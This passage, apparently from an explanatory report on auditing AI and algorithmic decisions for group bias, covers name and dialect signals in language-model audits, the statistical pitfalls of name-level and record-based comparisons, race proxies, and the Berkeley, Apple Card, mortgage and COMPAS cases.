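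Surveys of how people perceive names make the assumption harder to accept. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people are less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. The first two are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, and the other two among the children of less educated Black mothers. In a later paper with 7,695 respondents, Gaddis noted that people often perceive race and class together, which casts doubt on thousands of experiments. Auditors therefore face a trade-off. DaShawn signals race clearly but may also suggest a poorer background. If auditors use Nia and find no bias, that may only mean the model did not take the applicant to be Black.

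Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, measured what their own names conveyed. Their benchmark tests models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. It uses 30 full names, five for each combination of sex and three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). Ten volunteers rated every name with no résumé attached. They recognized the intended race every time, but they also saw other differences:

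- They read Black-coded names as lower in status in 56% of ratings, and white-coded names in none.
- They took the bearers of Hispanic-coded names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings, and nobody else.
- They found Black-coded names less familiar than white-coded ones (3.01 against 3.95 on average) but easier to pronounce (4.89 against 4.60).

Four language models also identified the intended race of every name, but they differed on status. One linked 93% of the Black-coded names to lower status, while another linked none. The strength of a name's class signal thus depends on the model, so a survey of people can't show how strong it is. The human panel was also small, and the researchers recruited it themselves.

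In four of the benchmark's 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, all in hiring, scores differed by group after correction for multiple tests. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. But the volunteers had also rated these names second-hardest to pronounce, so a preference for easy names could produce the same ranking. When Morla and colleagues dropped everyone who shared a surname with the hardest name, Geoffrey Schroeder, white men's names still scored lowest in three of the four combinations, and the gap grew in two. Pronunciation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though the researchers don't rule it out. They attribute the gap to everything the names convey, not to race alone.

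### How one odd name can look like a group gap

A single name can have associations unrelated to its group, such as with a notorious criminal or a character in a popular novel. Suppose an auditor pairs five names from group X with five from group Y and submits 40 applications under each name. Every X name and four of the Y names pass 24 times, but the fifth Y name passes only 8 times.

| Name pair | X passes | Y passes | Gap (points) | Only X passes | Only Y passes |
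|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| All | 60% | 52% | 8 | 24 | 8 |

McNemar's test on the 200 matched pairs gives 15² / 32 = 7.0, which is significant. The auditor might conclude that the model is biased against group Y, although it treats four of the five Y names exactly like the X names.

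The error is to count 200 independent pieces of evidence about the group when there are only five. If the names are the unit of analysis, the gaps are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40. Their average is 8 and their standard deviation is 17.9, so the standard error (the typical error of the average) is 17.9 / √5 = 8.0. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to 30 points, so the apparent group gap is no longer statistically significant.

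More applications would barely narrow this interval. Roughly:

standard error² = variance between name pairs / *K* + variance within name pairs / (*K* × *n*)

where *K* is the number of name pairs and *n* is the number of applications per name. Increasing *n* shrinks only the second term. Fifty name pairs with the same spread would bring the standard error down to about 2.5 points. If the auditor only wants to know how the model treats these ten particular names, the applications are the right unit. A claim about a group has to hold for names that the auditor didn't happen to choose.

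The sign-reversal test that Young and Matthews used on their six pain cases could never reach significance with five name pairs, because its smallest possible p-value would be 2/32, or about 0.06. Morla and colleagues used five names per group and accordingly say that their design can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of a group. They also dropped each name in turn to see how much the results depended on it. In one hiring test, removing the name Allison Schroeder changed the average spread of scores across the groups by 3.29 points.

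Comparing many groups or names creates a related problem, because the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores are. Morla and colleagues found this error in their own first draft. They had divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two runs of the same input, and they read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected ratio is 2.25 even with no bias. The gap across six groups should instead be compared with the gap between the highest and lowest of six runs of the same input.

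### Different signals for the same group

Even many well-chosen names are only one kind of signal. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether other signals of race and gender lead to the same conclusions. Their 14.8 million prompts came from imaginary users who asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone was breaking the law. The correct answer never depended on race or gender. Three models learned about the user in one of four ways:

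1. a first name, such as Tyrone;
2. an explicit label, such as "Black male";
3. an earlier conversation between a model and a real person from the group;
4. for race only, a version of the question in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules.

For each of the nine combinations of model and task, the researchers divided the average outcome for Black users by that for white users. In eight of the nine, at least two signals gave significant results in opposite directions. The same was true of gender. The researchers used the direction most signals supported as the reference. An audit with a single signal would have contradicted that reference in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

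The majority direction isn't necessarily the true one, and many of the gaps were small. OLMo2-7B, the model with the largest dialect gaps, had Black-to-white ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. With up to a million prompts per signal and task, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. The study provides strong evidence that the direction of a small gap depends on the signal, but it doesn't show that a large gap would reverse so easily.

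Tonneau and colleagues also compared how each signal changed the answers from prompt to prompt. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, while the changes for one group under different signals had a correlation of 0.66. They conclude that the choice of signal matters more than the choice of group. But this comparison can't rule out bias, because a correlation ignores uniform shifts. If a model always recommended that Black users ask for $2,000 less than otherwise identical white users, the correlation would still be 1.

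One reason for the inconsistency is that models hardly detect some signals. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. Models recognized every name in *AgentFairBench*, but there Morla and colleagues showed full names on their own, whereas Tonneau and colleagues placed a first name beside an unrelated question and allowed the answer "Unknown".

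The signals change the text in other ways. Conversations made the prompts longer and more complex, while dialect made them simpler by a standard readability formula. The readability score predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations.

### Recognizing a signal and acting on it

OLMo2-7B never inferred that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other models. Its answers may depend on the wording itself, which would make dialect a proxy. (A model's reply about a user's race is imperfect evidence of what influences its other answers.)

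The reverse can also happen. In Santiago, Chile, some surnames are associated with wealthy families and neighborhoods. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that make this association also use it in their decisions. It compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames controlled for rarity, because elite surnames also tend to be unusual.

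In a test of association, eight models each divided 100 points among possible universities and schools, from low to high status, for a person with a given surname. Every model gave high-status institutions more points for elite surnames than for common ones, with differences ranging from a non-significant 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight also gave these institutions significantly more points for elite surnames than for rare ones, so rarity doesn't explain the association.

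In a test of the effect on decisions, the same models scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared in three versions, with an elite surname, a common surname or no name. For five models, including Gemini, the difference between elite and common surnames was equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. Results for the other three models were less conclusive, but none showed a clear advantage for elite names.

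This is good evidence that a model that shows a strong stereotype when asked directly won't necessarily make biased decisions. It is weaker evidence on whether stereotypes ever predict decisions. The correlation between stereotypes and decision effects across models was 0.20, but with eight models and almost no variation in the decision effects, even a real relationship would be hard to detect. The profiles also gave the models clear evidence on four relevant criteria, and a stereotype might matter more when a model has little other information.

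Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with an elite or common surname about 3 points lower than profiles with no name, and those with a rare surname about 6 points lower. An auditor who compared only elite surnames with anonymous profiles might have mistaken this general effect of names for prejudice against the elite.

### Judging people by their dialect

Linguists have long used the matched-guise test to study attitudes to speech. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers, often without knowing that one person made both. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it to text:

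1. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".
2. They put each version into a prompt such as: A person who says "..." tends to be.
3. They recorded the probability of various next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. They averaged the log ratio of the two probabilities over all pairs.

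association of a trait with the dialect = average of ln(probability after African American English / probability after standard English)

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes ln 2, or 0.69. The researchers also ran the test on unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is more realistic but lets the topics differ.

The models tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English mostly with negative traits. GPT-4's top five were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When the prompt mentioned African Americans outright, its top five were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. The models also convicted speakers of African American English more often in imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence. When the statements in the two dialects had the same meaning, the conviction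 rates were 67.6% for African American English and 59.1% for standard English.

A model might penalize any nonstandard writing, whoever wrote it. Hofmann and colleagues therefore compared African American English with other kinds of nonstandard writing. The table shows how strongly each evoked the stereotypes of Black Americans that a 1933 study recorded.

| Comparison text | Strength | African American English | Strength |
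|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachian English | 0.015 | The same stories | 0.029 |
| Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) | The same stories | 0.029 |
| Random errors in about 25% of words | 0.048 | The original tweets | 0.097 |
| "Fixin to", a Southern form | 0.033 | "Finna" | 0.070 |
| An invented error ("he am going") | −0.005 | Eight real features | 0.013 to 0.111 |

African American English evoked the stereotypes more strongly in every comparison. The random errors were harder for the models to process, so difficulty understanding the dialect doesn't explain the result. But random errors and Appalachian English each produced about half the effect, which suggests that part of it is a reaction to nonstandard writing in general. The researchers note that both share features with African American English, so it is uncertain how much of the effect is specific to that dialect.

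These controls covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, three older model families, and measured only associations with adjectives. They don't show whether GPT-4's verdicts in the imaginary trials depended on this dialect in particular. Because overt stereotypes improved from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 while dialect stereotypes did not, Hofmann and colleagues also concluded that training on human feedback teaches models to hide racism. But those two models may differ in ways other than that training. *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used the same method, found unfavorable overt associations with African Americans in every model it tested.

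Later models still react to dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about short texts and their writers. On average, they called a person hireable 3 percentage points more often when the name was Black than when it was white, but 31 points less often when the text was in African American English than when it was in standard English. Every model showed both effects, so an audit based only on names would have found a bias in the opposite direction. The format of the task also affects dialect bias, according to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026).

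Törnberg found the largest gap in professional tone, where models answered "yes" 77 points less often for the dialect. A rule about formal English could explain that gap, since tone is a property of the text. It explains less well why 16 of the 19 models judged the dialect's speakers less intelligent. Törnberg compared the dialect only with standard English, so the experiment can't show whether equally informal writing by other groups would be treated the same way. Testing that would require controls like those of Hofmann and colleagues, applied to current models and to the decision itself.

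### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

Better controls would not satisfy the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argued in 2019 that applying the "but for" test to race relies on a mistaken idea of what race is. On her view, differences in status, neighborhood or speech, and what people make of them, are part of what makes a group a race, rather than effects of a trait that exists separately from its social meaning. An experimenter who removes all these differences to isolate race therefore has nothing left to test.

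Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu developed the argument for machine learning in 2020, using the example of sex. Researchers often draw causal diagrams in which sex influences another variable, such as choice of university department. This assumes that one variable could in principle change while the other stays fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some features treated as effects of sex partly constitute it as a social category. Similarly, nobody could measure the effect of being a chess queen by turning a queen into a pawn and keeping its moves, because those moves are what make it a queen. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, cites a similar criticism by Drage and Mackereth of companies that claim to strip race and gender from hiring software.

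Morla and colleagues reply that an audit can change a name or a sentence, which is a clear intervention, and estimate the effect of that signal on the model without changing anyone's race. This answers the worry that the experiment makes no sense. But to call the effect racial discrimination, an auditor still has to explain why a response to the signal counts as a response to race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that only an account of what race means in a society can supply that explanation.

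The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered another reply in 2016. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a combination of elements such as dialect, neighborhood, class and skin color. Researchers can't assign the whole bundle to someone, but they can study exposure to a racial signal, or vary one element among members of the same group. An auditor could compare Black-coded names that suggest different classes. If a model rates two such names, say DaShawn and Nia, equally, class is unlikely to explain much of a gap between Black-coded and white-coded names.

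Measuring the separate effects of what a name signals doesn't settle which of them count as racial bias. Suppose a model passes applicants with Black-coded names 5 percentage points less often than applicants with white-coded names, but only 2 points less often when the names suggest the same class. One auditor might report a racial gap of 2 points and a class gap of 3. Kohler-Hausmann could object that assuming Black applicants are poor is itself a form of racial discrimination, so the racial gap is 5 points. Both can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether class should be held fixed.

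## Controlling for other factors in records of decisions

In the tests described so far, the auditor chooses what the model reads. A regulator or journalist often has only a file of decisions that a lender or employer has already made, and can't resubmit anyone's application under another name. Instead, they usually compare people from different groups whose other recorded characteristics are alike. The result can depend heavily on which characteristics they control for. Much of what statisticians know about this comes from decisions made by people, but the arithmetic is the same when a model decides.

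### A gap that reverses

For the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate programs. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated the difference in a 1975 paper. Individual departments made the decisions, and within departments the gap largely disappeared. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

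Two departments are enough to show the effect. The figures come from *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998), which labels Berkeley's six largest departments A to F.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Both | 1,198 | 45% | 449 | 25% |

Women did better than men in each department but much worse in the two combined, because 76% of the women applied to department F, compared with 31% of the men. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

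Across all six departments, the admission rates were 45% for men and 30% for women. Freedman and colleagues averaged each sex's six rates, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. This shows what the overall rates would have been if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions. The weighted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, so a 15-point gap against women becomes a 4-point gap in their favor.

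### What the reversal leaves open

Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that earlier influences had steered women toward crowded fields. The figures fit that account but also fit others. The few women who applied to department A may have been much stronger candidates than the men, in which case even their 82% admission rate could be too low. Women may also have avoided some departments because those departments treated them badly.

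The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that a hidden factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, could mislead the analysis. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, point out that most later discussions of the case ignore this objection. An invented department shows how it works. The department prefers state residents and also marks women down:

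| Applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| State residents | 24 of 40 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Others | 21 of 60 (35%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| All | 45 of 100 (45%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

A woman's chance of admission is 10 percentage points lower than that of a man from the same place. If the records leave out residence, the department appears to treat men and women equally.

Bhadane and colleagues asked what the Berkeley records could prove if a hidden factor might influence both where people applied and whether they got in. For each department, their test calculates the share of all male applicants to Berkeley who both applied to that department and got in, calculates the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for rejections and adds the two results. Given their other assumptions, a total above 1 in any department would mean that sex directly affected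 admissions. The highest total at Berkeley is about 0.32, so they call the fairness of the decisions "undecidable".

That verdict would have been the same even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The highest total would still have been only 0.44, because no department attracted a large enough share of applicants, and a sufficiently strange hidden factor could explain even that pattern. *Evidence for Police Discrimination*, a philosophical paper, similarly argues from Simpson's paradox that comparisons of rates are no evidence for or against discrimination without assumptions about what causes what. In practice, an auditor has to ask how strong a hidden factor could plausibly be.

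### The effect of a missing factor

Auditors usually hold recorded factors fixed with a regression, which estimates how a decision varies with group membership among people whose other recorded details are the same. Leaving out a relevant factor changes the estimate by a predictable amount:

estimated gap = true gap + effect of the missing factor × the groups' difference in it

In symbols:

τ̂ = τ + γδ

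Here τ̂ is the gap estimated without the missing factor, and τ is the gap with that factor held fixed. γ is how much the factor changes the decision for members of the same group, and δ is the average difference in the factor between groups whose records are otherwise alike.

In the invented department, τ is −10 points for women. State residency adds 25 points to anyone's chance, so γ is 25. Residents make up 80% of the women and 40% of the men, so δ is 0.40. The estimated gap is −10 + 25 × 0.40 = 0. If the shares of residents were reversed, δ would be −0.40 and the gap would appear to be −20 points, twice its true size. Leaving out a factor does not bias the estimate if the factor has no effect on the decision or is equally common in both groups. The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression, but only a guide for models of log-odds.

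Sensitivity analysis uses the formula in reverse to calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose a lender's approval rate for group X is 10 percentage points lower than for group Y after the auditor controls for the recorded factors. If the missing factor is 20 points less common in X, it would have to raise a person's chance of approval by 50 points to explain the whole gap. The auditor can compare this with the effects of the recorded factors. If even a clean payment history adds only 15 points, an unrecorded factor that adds 50 is implausible.

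Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a convenient summary in 2020, the robustness value. It considers a missing factor that explains equal shares of the variation in group membership and in the decision, after the recorded controls have explained what they can. The robustness value is the share needed to bring the estimated gap to zero:

robustness value = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

where *f* is the estimated gap divided by its standard error and then by the square root of the number of records (strictly, the degrees of freedom, which are slightly fewer).

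Suppose the gap is 10 times its standard error, which practically rules out chance. With 10,000 records, *f* is 0.1 and the robustness value is 9.5%, but with a million records, *f* is 0.01 and the robustness value is 1%. In a very large file, a weak missing factor could therefore explain even a highly significant gap.

### Controlling for too much

Controlling for every recorded factor can hide a real disparity. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this error included-variable bias, and Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) examine it in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*.

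The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared Black and white employees with the same schooling and missed most of the harm. Controls can also hide deliberate discrimination, such as redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighborhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighborhood would have found no racial disparity.

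The same thing happens if the way a group was treated has already affected the control. Suppose a hiring model gives each applicant a leadership score and then interviews everyone who scores above 70. If the model gives women lower scores for the same experience, men and women with equal scores will still have equal chances of an interview. Controlling for the score removes the gap because the bias is in the score. Department choice at Berkeley would be a similar control if some departments had driven women away.

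Whether to control for a factor therefore depends on the question. In the warehouse example, controlling for the employment gap correctly shows that the model ignores ethnicity, but it also hides the rule's effect on group X, which someone asking whether the rule is justified needs to know.

Jung and colleagues' solution, risk-adjusted regression, is meant for that second purpose. It has three steps:

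1. Use all the recorded information to predict the outcome that the decision is supposed to depend on, such as whether a borrower will default.
2. Compare decisions between groups among people with the same predicted risk, with no other controls.
3. Test how far an unrecorded factor could change the result.

They applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who suspects that a stopped person has a weapon may frisk them (pat down their clothing). Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table compares the odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people with the odds for white people.

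| Held fixed | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Predicted risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Predicted risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything nearly removed the disparity, partly because this included details such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for risk made the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because an estimated 2.7% of the white people officers stopped were armed, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people they stopped.

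A risk-adjusted disparity can arise without group-directed bias. Jung and colleagues also simulated stops in which race played no part in the decision to frisk, and still found risk-adjusted odds of 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. The simulated officers responded to details that were correlated with race but poorly matched to risk. The regression with every control correctly found almost no direct effect of race in those data. An auditor should therefore control for all of a model's other inputs to learn whether it responds to the group, and control for risk to learn whether it burdens one group more than the task requires.

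The second comparison is only as good as the prediction of risk. Officers found weapons only on people they frisked, and they may have noticed things they didn't write down. In the sensitivity analysis, a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon did not remove the disparity. To check whether tripling was a severe enough test, the researchers deleted 20 recorded circumstances from their simulated data, and the resulting range still covered the true answer. The method also needs a measurable aim. Finding a weapon is one, but a model that grades essays or weighs moral dilemmas has nothing equivalent. (Outcome tests, which compare how often decisions turn out well in each group, need a measurable result too.)

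### When the auditor has to guess race

Many records don't state anyone's race. US law generally bars lenders from collecting it outside mortgage lending, so regulators have inferred it from names and addresses, most prominently in a series of auto-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sources of information:

probability of a race = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / the sum of this product over all races

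Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. Someone with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 4,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighborhood figures gives 0.0006 for Black and 0.0001 for white, so the probability that the person is Black is 0.0006 / 0.0007, or about 86%.

Auditors then often assign each person their most likely race and treat the guess as fact. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tests the consequences on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. The study assigns each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. It then compares the premium gap between Black and white voters based on reported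 race with the gap based on race guessed from first name, surname and address.

| Calculation | Black–white gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Reported race | $2.66 |
| Guessed race, counting only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| Guessed race, actual premiums | $3.42 |

The middle row shows the effect of mislabeling alone. About 22% of the voters whom the method labeled Black were white, and it labeled 32% of Black voters white. Each labeled group is therefore a mixture, which brings the two groups' averages closer together. For this row, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race before comparing the labeled groups.

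With the actual premiums, guessing race instead overstated the gap. The method is more likely to label people Black if they live in a mostly Black area, whatever their race, and premiums in such areas tended to be higher. The gap based on guessed race therefore partly reflected where people lived. Even after controlling for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $2.27 with guessed race and $1.74 with reported race. However, these premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, so errors linked to location probably mattered more than they would in most data.

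Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the shrinkage for two groups in a single area, assuming that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race there:

estimated gap = true gap × (1 − *m*)

where *m* adds together the share of wrong labels in each labeled group. If 10% of one group's labels and 20% of the other's are wrong, a true gap of 10 points will look like 7.

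Keeping the probabilities for each person's race, instead of choosing the most likely one, can give better estimates of group sizes. When Chasalow and colleagues estimated the makeup of Florida's electorate, assigning the most likely race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4. But better estimates of group sizes don't guarantee a correct estimate of the gap in decisions between groups, because the remaining errors may be related to the decision. An auditor who relies on guessed race should check the method on a sample of people whose race is known.

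### The Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times as high as his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar difference, and the complaints grew into a public debate about sexist algorithms. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

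A lender considers each person's own credit history as well as their money, so a couple who share their money are not necessarily a matched pair. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had one. The bank could explain every decision that people had complained about to the Department, citing factors such as debt, income and missed payments.

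The Department also ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New York. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or through a neutral policy. It did criticize the bank for its customer service and for failing to explain decisions.

The investigation settled the original complaint, since a gap between spouses with different credit histories doesn't show that the bank's model responded to sex. Its broader finding is harder to assess because the report doesn't list the factors that the Department held fixed or give the size of any remaining gap. Readers therefore can't tell whether the regression controlled for too much or how small a difference it could have detected. For example, if wives more often use a card in their husband's name, they will build less credit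 history of their own, and comparing people with equal histories will hide the effect of that. The Department acknowledged that credit scores can carry past discrimination into present decisions even when a lender follows the law.

### Mortgage denials

In August 2021, the news organization The Markup published an analysis of more than two million applications for conventional mortgages to buy homes. Martinez and Kirchner, in *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms*, reported that lenders in 2019 were 80% more likely to deny Black applicants than white applicants who were similar on the 17 factors in the statistical analysis. The figures were 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants.

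The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that these factors did not include credit scores and that the analysis left out government-backed loans. The Real Deal's *Secret bias in mortgage algorithms hurts borrowers of color* (2021) explains that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy about half of US mortgages, require a score of at least 620. White applicants reach that score more easily, and lenders avoid making conventional loans that they can't sell. Credit scores therefore affect the decision and differ between the groups, which are the two conditions under which leaving out a factor distorts an estimate.

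The reporters replied that the industry groups had not identified any flaw in the calculations. According to CBS News, the reporters also said that government-backed loans have different approval thresholds and attract borrowers who wouldn't otherwise qualify, which is a good reason to analyze them separately. The Real Deal adds that credit scores are missing from the public data because the industry lobbied to keep them out. That lobbying makes the industry's objection less sympathetic, but the missing scores could matter just as much.

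Lenders' stated reasons for denial allow a rough estimate of how much credit history contributes to the disparities. According to National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning, MBA fires back*, lenders cited credit history in 32.5% of denials of Black applicants, 21.3% for Latino applicants and 20.9% for white applicants. If these shares hold for the loans in the analysis, and lenders had instead approved everyone they denied for credit history, the ratio of Black to white denials would fall from 1.80 to 1.80 × 0.675 / 0.791 = 1.54. The ratio for Latino applicants would hardly change, from 1.40 to 1.39. On these assumptions, credit history explains about a third of the excess for Black applicants and almost none for Latino applicants. Its true contribution could be larger, since a low credit score can also influence denials that lenders attribute to other reasons.

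Large gaps remained after 17 controls, and the bankers' spokesperson acknowledged the disparities. This does not show that lenders treated equally creditworthy people differently. The data also cannot show that algorithms caused the gaps, despite the article's title, because they record a lender's final decision but not whether software or a loan officer made it. Adding credit scores would answer the industry's objection, but it could hide a disparity if the scores underrate some groups' ability to repay.

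## Comparing judgments with known outcomes

The mortgage records could not show which rejected applicants would have repaid. In some fields, the right answer eventually becomes known. For example, a biopsy confirms or rules out a tumor, or a student suspected of cheating turns out to have written the essay. An auditor with these outcomes can check whether a model makes more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, about one group than about others.

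For yes-or-no predictions, most of these checks use four numbers:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group for whom the predicted event happens.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the event whom the model flags anyway.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the event whom the model fails to flag.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people for whom the event happens.

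Some models give a score instead of a yes or no. Such a model is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the event, regardless of group.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its design is much older than a language model's. A formula combines 137 variables, including age, criminal record and answers to questions about work, into a score from 1 to 10. Its documentation does not list race as an input. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

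In 2016, the news organization ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had been arrested again within two years. It counted a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The results for Black and white defendants come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, except the base rates, which are calculated from its counts.

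| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

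Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row of the table. A medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten of the people who received one reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS on related grounds later that year in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that ProPublica had ignored the accepted standard for bias in educational and psychological tests, which is whether a given score predicts the same result in each group. COMPAS did well by that standard. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The rates were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores.

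Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories, but their own table shows that this choice did not create the imbalance. When they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false-positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which narrowed the gap in percentage points but increased the ratio between the rates.

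ProPublica replied that Northpointe had taken the point of view of its customers, mainly judges. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled, and that chance depended heavily on race.

### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four numbers are tied together:

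FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the number of people who reoffend for each person who does not. Multiplying it by (1 − FNR) leaves only the reoffenders whom the model flags. The middle factor is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. The table shows an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
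|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 200 / 500 = 0.40 | 120 / 700 = 0.17 |

The model flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are correct equally often, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect model can equalize all three measures.

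The identity also implies that the difference in base rates accounts for roughly 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points in the COMPAS gap. With the PPV and FNR for Black defendants but the base rate for white defendants, the false-positive rate would have been 27% instead of 45%. With the PPV and FNR for white defendants but the 51% base rate for Black defendants, it would have been 38% instead of 23%.

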